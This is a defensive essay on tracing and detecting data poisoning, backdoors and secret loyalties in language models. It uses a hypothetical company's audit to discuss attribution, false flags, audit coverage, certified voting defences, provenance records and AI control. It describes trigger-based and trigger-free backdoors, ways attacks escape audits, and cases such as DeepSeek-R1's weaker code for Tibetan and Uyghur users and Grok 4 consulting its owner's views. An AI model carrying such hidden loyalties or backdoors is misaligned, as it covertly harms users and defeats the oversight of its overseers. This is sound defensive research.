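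Brackenware can distinguish between some of these possibilities if it kept a tamper-proof copy of what the employee submitted and can compare it with the version used in training. If the submitted version was clean, suspicion shifts to anyone who had access to the server. If it was already poisoned, the investigator can check where and when the employee's account was in use, and whether the same text appears in public code.

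Brackenware has no training data to examine for the base model. It can report its findings to the site that hosts the model and ask who uploaded the file, but it may get only an account name.

### From a beneficiary to an attacker

Identifying who wrote the poisoned examples does not establish who wanted them written. Asking who benefits is a reasonable way to choose the first suspects, but it is much weaker as proof, partly because a rival can plant a bias to discredit its apparent beneficiary. For example, a cloud provider's rival could have a model poisoned so that it recommends the provider, then benefit from the scandal when the bias is discovered.

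Such an attack is a false flag, an operation meant to make somebody else look responsible. It works only if people discover the bias, so a very conspicuous bias should make an investigator more suspicious of a false flag. Suppose Brackenware has established that somebody bribed the contractor's employee. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the provider's management paid, a 30% chance that somebody connected with the provider paid without management's knowledge, and a 10% chance that a rival paid. Then it learns that the bias was so crude that any customer would have noticed it within a day. If a rival would make the bias that obvious 50% of the time, and the other suspects would do so 10% of the time, the chance of a false flag rises from 10% to about 36%. The provider's management is still the most likely suspect, at 43%, but Brackenware would be foolish to accuse it publicly.

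Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks have faced this problem for longer. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan distinguish between how an intrusion worked, what kind of operation it was part of, and who was responsible and why. They argue that investigators reduce uncertainty by degrees, though people wrongly treat attribution as a technical problem that is either solved or not. How far investigators get depends partly on the political stakes, in their view. A company tracing poisoned data can likewise choose how much effort to spend, depending on what it plans to do with the answer. It may need little certainty to remove 50 examples, more to end a contract, and a great deal to accuse a government.

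The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea shows that technical evidence can mislead. Malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' website and wireless network around the opening ceremony. One part of the program matched tools used by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and other parts resembled the work of Chinese groups. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the data pointing to Lazarus did not fit the rest of the program, so somebody had probably copied it in as a decoy. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia had a motive, since the Olympic authorities had banned its team over doping.

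An investigator should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. An attacker can easily mislead investigators by planting a bias that favours someone else, writing comments in a foreign language or opening an account in a false name. It is much harder to forge matching logs on different companies' systems or a bank's record of a payment.

The original complaint may be false too. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could construct a failure that their method would wrongly trace to an innocent data provider. They expect this to be difficult without access to the training data, but still want a person to confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision. Gao and colleagues assume that users report harmful code honestly, and recommend human review to screen out fabricated reports. RAGForensics seems especially exposed because it looks for texts that support the reported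 answer, whether or not they are true. Someone who reported a correct answer as wrong might get legitimate texts removed. Brackenware should check that it can reproduce the failure on its own copy of the assistant before tracing it.

### Two cases of disputed intent

A bias may also appear without anyone planting it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Without such a mention, 19% of its programs had serious flaws, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. In another test, the model built a website for a Uyghur community group without proper login checks, but made less serious mistakes on a similar website for a football fan club.

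CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write insecure code. If somebody had ordered it, the Chinese state would be the obvious suspect, since flaws in the software of Tibetan or Uyghur groups would make those groups easier to spy on. But CrowdStrike suggested that the behaviour might be a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold the state's values, and a model that has learned to treat certain groups as bad might also do worse work for them. Other researchers have found side effects at least as strange, such as models that became hostile to humans in general after fine-tuning on insecure code.

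A third possibility is that the training data contained little good code connected with Tibet. An investigator could test this with places that are just as rare in code but not politically sensitive, such as Bhutan. If flaws also increased for those places, a shortage of data would be the better explanation. If they increased only for sensitive subjects, political training would be more likely, but the test would not show whether the flaws were a side effect or deliberate sabotage.

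The small size of the effect is modest evidence against sabotage. A spy who wanted access to Tibetan systems would get more from one known weakness that appeared reliably than from various mistakes that became somewhat more common. But a saboteur might accept a small effect to avoid detection, so this evidence is far from conclusive. The code is equally unsafe for a Tibetan engineer whatever the explanation, and outsiders don't have the DeepSeek training data and internal messages that could settle the question.

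The evidence is better on why Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search for Musk's posts on the subject. The standing instructions he got it to reveal did not tell it to do this. Willison suspected that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of the company that built it that his opinion was relevant when someone asked for its own.

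The company, xAI, gave a similar explanation and changed the instructions. Alternatively, somebody may have trained the model to follow Musk, or rewarded answers that agreed with him without thinking about the consequences. Musk appears to benefit under all of these explanations, so asking who benefits doesn't help choose between them. The visible searches count somewhat against a planned secret loyalty, because whoever planted one would presumably have wanted to hide it. The change of instructions is weaker evidence. It shows that xAI could alter the behaviour, but xAI might have been able to alter an intended behaviour just as easily.

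*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues for more research on secret loyalties partly by citing a deployed model that consulted one person's views. The example is fair because it shows that a widely used model can favour a powerful person without any public announcement, even if nobody meant it to, though it doesn't show that anyone has planted a secret loyalty in a commercial model.

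### Whether catching an attacker once is enough

Another argument for testing a short list of possible principals is that defenders need to catch a secret loyalty only once per principal. Every such loyalty has an attacker behind it. If defenders can reliably trace the loyalty to that attacker, the company can fire the attacker, prosecutors can bring charges, and other AI companies can refuse to hire them. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, may recur in the next training run for the same reasons. Shan and colleagues make a similar point about poisoning in general, arguing that investigators need to identify an attacker only once, however many times the attacker tries.

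Having to stop an attacker only once is a real advantage for defenders, but it can take a long time. Suppose defenders detect 30% of attacks, trace half of those to the right person, and stop that person in 90% of the cases they trace. Each attack then has a 13.5% chance of being the attacker's last. On average, the attacker would make about seven attempts before being stopped, and about five of those would go undetected. If the loyalty can pass from one model to the next, a single undetected success may be enough. Removing the attacker also doesn't fix models that a disloyal AI has already helped to train.

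The threat of punishment may still prevent the first attempt. An engineer who faces the same 13.5% chance of being stopped, and would gain $100,000 from a successful attack, should refuse if being caught would cost more than about $640,000. Prison and the end of a well-paid career could easily cost that much. An executive who controls the investigation may reasonably expect a much smaller chance of punishment.

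A bigger weakness is that the argument moves from the principal to the attacker, but the two may be different parties. An engineer who plants a loyalty to himself is both, so firing him removes both. But if a cloud provider has bribed a contractor's employee, firing the employee leaves the provider free to bribe another. In that case, the claim holds only if investigators also identify the provider and can impose a penalty it cares about.

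The author makes an exception for states. A state may have skilled hackers who are hard to remove completely from a network, and its officers are unlikely to appear in a foreign court. The Russian officers charged over Olympic Destroyer, for example, would appear in one only if they left Russia or Russia handed them over. The author still expects attribution to harm a state, which seems right, since the state may lose a recruited engineer and a method of access that took years to establish. But the exception is a large one, because states are among the most likely attackers of leading AI companies.

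Accusing the wrong person causes further harm. If Brackenware fires an innocent employee, the real attacker keeps their access and learns that the company has stopped looking. Rose and colleagues point out that false accusations could also have legal consequences for innocent data owners. An industry-wide employment ban would make such a mistake much worse, so a ban should require better evidence than suspending one account does.

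### Using the findings to update the candidate list

Brackenware can update its list after each stage of an investigation, without waiting to learn who ordered the attack. For instance, if all 50 examples concern payroll systems, it should test whether the bias extends beyond payroll, including to other expensive choices such as databases. It should also search the rest of its data for similar wording.

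Once Brackenware identifies the contributor, it should look for further targets by reviewing everything that person wrote or could have changed, including examples that have nothing to do with cloud providers. If the contributor is an engineer who knew the customers' names, Brackenware should move the entries for those customers up its list of likely targets. If an outsider stole the contributor's account, Brackenware should instead ask what else that outsider could reach.

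Brackenware should be more cautious about conclusions about the principal. Suppose it decides that the cloud provider paid for the attack, and from then on tests only for bias towards that provider. A rival that had framed the provider could then try something else while Brackenware watched the wrong company. Keeping both companies on the list of suspects, with a rough probability for each, requires only a few extra tests.

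The list should also include biases that nobody introduced on purpose. If Brackenware had built its assistant on DeepSeek-R1, it would need to test the code the assistant wrote for Tibetan customers, whether or not anybody had intended the flaws. It should also repeat the test whenever it changed the base model, since firing somebody would not have fixed the problem.

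## When the real target is not on the list

Suppose Brackenware tests all 13 entries on its candidate list and finds nothing. A poisoned assistant can still pass this audit if the attack has an off-list target, meaning one that the list omits. The result is therefore not enough for Brackenware's managers to tell customers that the assistant is safe.

### What a clean audit leaves

A clean result should reassure Brackenware more when the list has higher coverage, which is the chance that the target of a real attack is on the list. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody has poisoned the assistant, the list has 80% coverage, and the tests detect 90% of attacks on listed targets but none on unlisted ones. A zero detection rate for unlisted targets is realistic for a narrow secret loyalty, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing until they knew the principal's name.

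Of 1,000 assistants in this position, 50 would contain poison, 40 with a listed target and 10 with an unlisted one. The tests would catch 36 of the 40, leaving 964 assistants with clean results, 14 of them poisoned. A clean audit therefore lowers the chance of poisoning from 5% to about 1.5%, and 71% of the remaining risk (10 of the 14) comes from targets that are not on the list. If the list had covered every target, the tests would have caught 45 of the 50, and a clean audit would have lowered the chance to about 0.5%.

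If p is the chance of poisoning before the audit, c the coverage and d the detection rate for listed targets, the chance after a clean audit is:

p × (1 − c × d) ÷ (1 − p × c × d)

The table gives the result for a 5% starting chance.

| Coverage | 50% detection | 90% detection | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 95% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
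| 50% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 4.0% |

At 50% coverage, improving the tests from 90% detection to 100% hardly changes the chance of poisoning. At 80%, perfect tests would still leave a 1.0% chance, and Brackenware could get the same benefit by keeping its present tests and raising coverage to 90%. A second run of the same audit would lower the chance only from 1.5% to 1.1%, even if it had a fresh 90% chance of catching whatever the first missed.

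Coverage is hard to estimate because it depends on attacks nobody at Brackenware has imagined. The number of entries is a poor guide, since one likely target can matter more than ten unlikely ones. A better check is to ask outsiders, such as a bank's security staff, to write down ten likely targets without seeing the list. If six of the ten are on it, 60% is a more sensible first guess at coverage than 80%. Even 60% may be too high, because security staff everywhere read about the same attacks and are likely to overlook the same things.

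Experiments can make a search look better than it is if the researchers know the answer is on the list. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. One of its searches added each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings, but the researchers had put it into the pool alongside random tokens. If a model's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, a random pool of that size would include a given one-token trigger only about 12% of the time. A defender could try the whole vocabulary with about eight times as much computation, but there are far too many longer phrases to try them all.

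### How lists fail

A list of likely attackers can omit a real one. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the security researcher who weakened DeepSeek R1's safeguards in 2025 acted alone. He doesn't fit any of their four attacker profiles, although they use his attack as their real example of the danger.

One warning sign of a missing actor is a change that nobody on the list would want. For example, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) concerns backdoors that make a model's answers longer and more expensive. A company that sells computing by the token might want this, and so might a rival trying to drive away Brackenware's customers, but neither motive appears in Brackenware's tables. Brackenware would probably notice the attack in its computing bills before any of its security tests found it.

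The list can also have the right actor but the wrong victim. Suppose the state that wants to eavesdrop on the radio maker's customers decides to attack the small bank that runs the radio maker's payroll, because the payroll shows who works on military contracts. Brackenware's tests of radio code would all pass. Without a theory about who would attack whom, Brackenware can still count errors and complaints by customer and look for a group of users with more of them than similar groups.

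An attack on an unexpected target can be very effective and still escape notice. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The strongest version worked in 55% to 100% of those answers, depending on the model, and almost never affected others. The researchers call this the stealthiest attack in their collection because it has no special trigger word and a defender who doesn't already suspect that Musk is the target won't notice it.

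Hughes and colleagues did find an indirect sign of poisoning in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The scores of poisoned models differed by up to 10% from those of clean models trained on otherwise similar data. They tended to rise when the attack changed the model's opinions and fall when it removed the model's safeguards. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring such scores as a defence, but a defender rarely has a comparable clean model. Brackenware could compare its assistant with the base model, although fine-tuning on unpoisoned data can change the scores too.

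Sometimes an entry on the list is roughly right but too broad or too narrow. "Flaws in code for banks" is too broad if the attack affects only the program that approves transfers. Suppose Brackenware tests 200 banking jobs, five of which involve that program. If the assistant normally makes a serious mistake in 4% of jobs, the testers expect eight mistakes. With the backdoor they would see about 13, which could easily be bad luck. The failure of all five transfer jobs would be the clue.

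An entry that is too narrow can be easier to correct, because the effect often spreads to similar names. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to drop its safeguards when a prompt contained phrases such as "President Biden". Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not in the poisoned examples, then had the same effect up to 97% of the time. A tester who had listed only Trump would have found the backdoor but could have wrongly concluded that it was about Trump. If several comparison names also produce the behaviour, the tester should widen the entry.

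The hardest failure to anticipate is an effect on a task that the poisoned data doesn't contain. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun et al., 2026) showed that poisoned training examples can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks while improving its scores on standard benchmarks. Searching the training data for a listed target can therefore miss the attack. Brackenware might find nothing suspicious in any example that mentions the radio maker and still have an assistant that writes flawed radio code. A dataset that makes the model better at mathematics may also still be harmful.

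The warning sign is a change in the assistant's behaviour that nobody would expect from the training data. If all of the contractor's examples are about databases, but the assistant has started to recommend a different email provider, Brackenware should find out why. To notice such a change, it needs to run the same broad set of jobs before and after each round of fine-tuning, including jobs unrelated to the new examples.

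### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A wrong list can also make a backdoor harder to remove. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. A direction chosen using six general questions from earlier Anthropic work worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but as they point out, a user wouldn't know the trigger.

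No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Sometimes the damage appeared only in the models' written answers and not in multiple-choice tests. A defender who tried steering as a precaution could therefore end up with a worse model that still had its backdoor.

This is a practical problem for companies that download models. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. This removal changes the model's parameters, so companies can't tell from a difference alone whether the uploader also added a backdoor. If Brackenware had doubts about such a model, it would do better to choose another than to rely on steering.

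### Records of where data came from

Some protections work whatever the attacker's target is, such as keeping a signed record of everything that went into a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes records that identify the exact version of each dataset, the training code, the software and hardware, and the start and end times of the run. A digital signature ties the record to the finished model file, so a customer can check that it describes the file they received. The check fails if somebody substitutes another model or alters a dataset after the company has approved it.

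The record doesn't show whether the approved data was clean. An accurate record of 50 poisoned examples would help Brackenware trace the attack later, but the assistant would still learn from them.

Current records also have gaps. *TAIBOM* (2025) reports that one common format, SPDX, can store a file's checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) but has no structured way to track versions of a dataset. Another, CycloneDX, can represent the versions but can't systematically link them to a particular model. Widely used datasets often have missing or ambiguous information about their origins, which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says undermines attempts to verify training. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that such records don't cover the text templates that steer a model in use. An attacker could change the model's behaviour by altering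 a template, and every record of its training would still be correct.

Recording each example's author and date is easy. Protecting the training run is harder, because the model's parameters keep changing and there is no fixed version to check them against. Banerjee and Aarne say that a full audit trail would require a snapshot at every training step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each snapshot takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a run of 3,000 steps would need 42 terabytes. Saving every hundredth step would reduce this to 420 gigabytes, but somebody could interfere between snapshots.

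### Certified defences

A certified defence mathematically guarantees that changing up to a certain number of training examples cannot change a particular answer, whoever the attacker is and whatever the changed examples contain.

The usual method is to divide the training data into groups, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. Each example belongs to only one group, so changing it can affect only one vote. At worst, the attacker moves that vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. An answer that leads by at least 2k + 1 votes is therefore safe against changes to up to k examples. If 400 of 500 models vote to ask the user for confirmation and 100 vote to transfer the money, the lead is 300, and the result is safe against up to 149 changed examples.

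*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two guarantees for language models. "Stability" means that the attacker can't change the answer at all. "Validity" means that the attacker can't make the model produce any output that the defender has listed as harmful. Stability needs no such list, but validity gives no protection against a harmful output that the defender forgot to include.

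One test of validity used an agent that chose among 150 tools. The 50,000 fine-tuning examples were divided into 500 groups of 100, and every valid tool call except the chosen one was counted as harmful, so there was no need to guess what an attacker would want. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different call. A version that needed less computation trained only the last three layers of each model.

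| Version | Median guarantee | Correct tool chosen | Time per answer on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | – | 40% | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, all layers trained | 249 examples | 67% | 150 seconds |
| 500 models, last three layers trained | 163 examples | 54% | About 25 seconds |

Few programmers would wait 150 seconds for each tool call. Running all the models at once would bring the delay back to 0.3 seconds, but Brackenware would have to pay for much more hardware. The models in this test were also small, with about 1 billion parameters each.

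The guarantee is much weaker for ordinary text, where an attacker could want almost anything. In a separate test with 20 groups, the best stability method guaranteed only about the first eight tokens of an answer when one example was changed, and about one token when nine were changed. Voting did better in practice than these guarantees suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker used an existing attack to poison 10% of the data, it succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models but less than 6% of the time with voting. An attacker who knew about the vote might do better, and Ghitu and Wicker still consider backdoors with triggers an open problem.

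More groups allow a stronger guarantee, but each model then learns from less data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives an extreme case in models that learn from networks of linked items. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the data was so sparse that about 10 groups was the practical limit, which gave hardly any useful protection against even one change. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), however, found that a few models that are individually hard to poison can give a stronger guarantee than a large number of weaker ones, at least against changed labels.

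Brackenware could use voting to limit what a single contractor employee can do. Suppose 200 people each wrote 250 examples. If Brackenware spread the examples randomly over 500 groups, one corrupt worker could influence up to 250 votes, slightly more than the median guarantee. If it put each worker's examples in a separate group, a corrupt worker would control one vote out of 200, and a lead of three votes would be enough to protect an answer. Voting wouldn't help against an engineer who could alter the finished models, or against a poisoned base model, since all 200 models would start with the same backdoor and might vote for the same wrong answer.

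### Limits on what the model may do

A defender can also restrict the model's actions. For example, if an agent can't connect to unapproved addresses, the download in the file-path backdoor fails, whichever company's name is in the path. Brackenware doesn't need to know the trigger, the victim or the principal to set this limit.

Banerjee and Aarne include such measures in what they call AI control, which aims to detect and block malicious behaviour while people use a model, since its developer may never be certain that it is clean. They consider AI control, the security of training systems, and the auditing of data and models all significantly underdeveloped.

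A defender can sometimes prove that a kind of harm is impossible without asking who would want to cause it. One example involves an attack that isn't data poisoning, because it changes the model's architecture. Companies often process several users' requests together in a batch, and somebody who had altered the architecture could use this to read or change other users' requests and answers. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* presents a check that proves whether one user's input can affect another user's answer. The check found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that unintentionally leaked information between requests.

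The drawback of limits is mostly inconvenience. If the assistant runs 2,000 commands a day for a customer, 3% of them need an outside connection, and an engineer takes a minute to approve each connection, the customer loses an hour of work a day. Engineers who approve 60 harmless requests every day may also stop reading them. A list of approved addresses would avoid most of this work, but somebody would have to maintain it.

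Limits on a model's access are much less useful when the harm is in what the model writes. An assistant with no internet access can still recommend an overpriced database or put a security flaw into code that an engineer later installs. A second reviewer, which could be another AI model, can help catch the security flaw.

### Comparing models from different developers

An attacker who has poisoned one company's model has probably not poisoned its competitors' models in the same way. A defender can therefore give several models the same job and compare their answers. If Brackenware's assistant recommends one cloud provider in 80% of cases and three unrelated models each do so in about 30%, the company has reason to investigate, even if that provider was never on its list.

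A single disagreement is weak evidence of poisoning, since clean models often give different advice. If two models disagree on 200 of 1,000 recommendations, Brackenware can't investigate them all, so it should check whether the differences consistently favour the same party. The comparison can only reveal behaviour that the test questions trigger, so ordinary conversations can expose an unexpected beneficiary but not a backdoor that needs a password.

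The models may also share a source of poison. Propaganda on the public web can reach every developer that collects it. One model may also be a "student" trained on the answers of another, its "teacher", in a process called distillation. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) notes that students can inherit unwanted traits even after a developer removes the answers that obviously show them. Brackenware should therefore choose models with separate training histories where it can. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes applying the same idea during training, by using several teachers to reduce the transfer of hidden traits.

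Comparing answers with those of three other models roughly quadruples the cost of producing them. This is affordable for a test of a few thousand questions, but expensive for every customer job. Brackenware could reserve the comparison for important decisions, such as changes to a bank's payment system.

### How much effort to spend beyond the list

These protections reduce the harm from an off-list attack, but Brackenware would still like to detect one. Open-ended tests look for anything unusual about a model instead of a particular target. One such test compares a fine-tuned model's internal workings with those of its base model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this for individual neurons and found that it helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Brackenware has both versions of its assistant, so it could try this too. *Watch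 the Weights* (2025) also examines a model's parameters directly, partly because companies that release models often don't release the training data. For defenders who have the data, Rosser and colleagues developed a method that identified the poisoned trait without a list of suspects, in a controlled experiment with both poisoned and clean datasets.

How much time Brackenware should spend on such tests depends on what else it could do with that time. Suppose the company has 20 working days. Testing listed targets for 15 days would detect 85% of attacks on them, and another five days would raise this to 90%. In the example of 1,000 assistants, those last five days would catch two more attacks. After the first 15 days, 16 attacks would remain undetected, six on the list and 10 off it. To be equally useful, five days of open-ended testing would have to catch two of those 16, or 12.5%. If the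 list covered only 50% of attacks, open-ended testing would need to catch only about 4% of the undetected attacks.

There is a good argument that open-ended search can't meet even this modest standard. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful behaviour and were looking only for the situation that triggered it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, three automated prompt-search methods never found the planted trigger, and instead found general phrases that weakened the model's safeguards. Anyone who expects open-ended tests to catch 2% of the remaining attacks should spend all 20 days on the list.

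This argument is strongest for narrow backdoors. Open-ended search has done better at finding broader behaviour. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI investigator with no list of targets identified the hidden behaviour in about a third of its attempts, well above the 12.5% that Brackenware would need. The rate for a real attack is unknown and probably lower, since a careful attacker would avoid behaviour that was so easy to provoke.

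A test can also be useful without identifying the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues consider it a warning sign if many unrelated phrases can defeat a model's safeguards. In one of their poisoned models, the median random token made it comply with harmful requests 53% of the time. This weakness could have an innocent cause, such as careless fine-tuning, but Brackenware would still have a good reason to reject a base model that had it.

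Brackenware could reasonably start by spending about a quarter of its time on the base model on open-ended tests, since this is where it knows least about the possible attackers. For the fine-tuning data, the share could be perhaps a tenth, because the company knows who wrote each example and can search for listed targets directly. These shares are judgements, and Brackenware should change them if it learns more about what its tests can find. To learn more, it can ask an outside team to plant a harmless hidden behaviour in a test copy of the assistant without telling the testers what it is. If the open-ended tests miss ten such behaviours in a row, Brackenware would have little reason to increase their share, although their true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

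### When to revise the list

Brackenware should review the list before each release and whenever it changes the base model, a data supplier or the assistant's abilities. A warning sign should prompt an immediate review, even if nobody can yet explain it. For example, if one bank reports twice as many serious mistakes as the others, testers can add "unexplained mistakes for this bank" to the list, leave the behaviour and principal blank, and fill them in later.

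When the company adds a target to the list, it should also run the new tests on the versions that customers already use. The earlier clean results didn't cover that target, and the attack may have been there for months.

If a target becomes less likely, Brackenware can test it occasionally instead of deleting it, since an attacker who learns it was dropped may switch to it. But if the list only grows, there will be less time for each entry, so the company should still remove entries once the reason for including them no longer applies.

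Brackenware should also record problems that it learns about from sources other than its own tests, such as complaints or outside researchers, and note whether each target was on the list at the time. Problems found by the tests can't be used to estimate coverage, because the tests mostly find listed targets. Suppose that complaints reveal four cases of poisoning, and only two of the targets were on the list. The obvious estimate of coverage is 50%, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. If Brackenware lowered its estimate from 80% to 50%, the chance of poisoning after a clean audit would rise from 1.5% to 2.8%. It would be higher still if the original 5% was too low, as four attacks in the company's own products might suggest.
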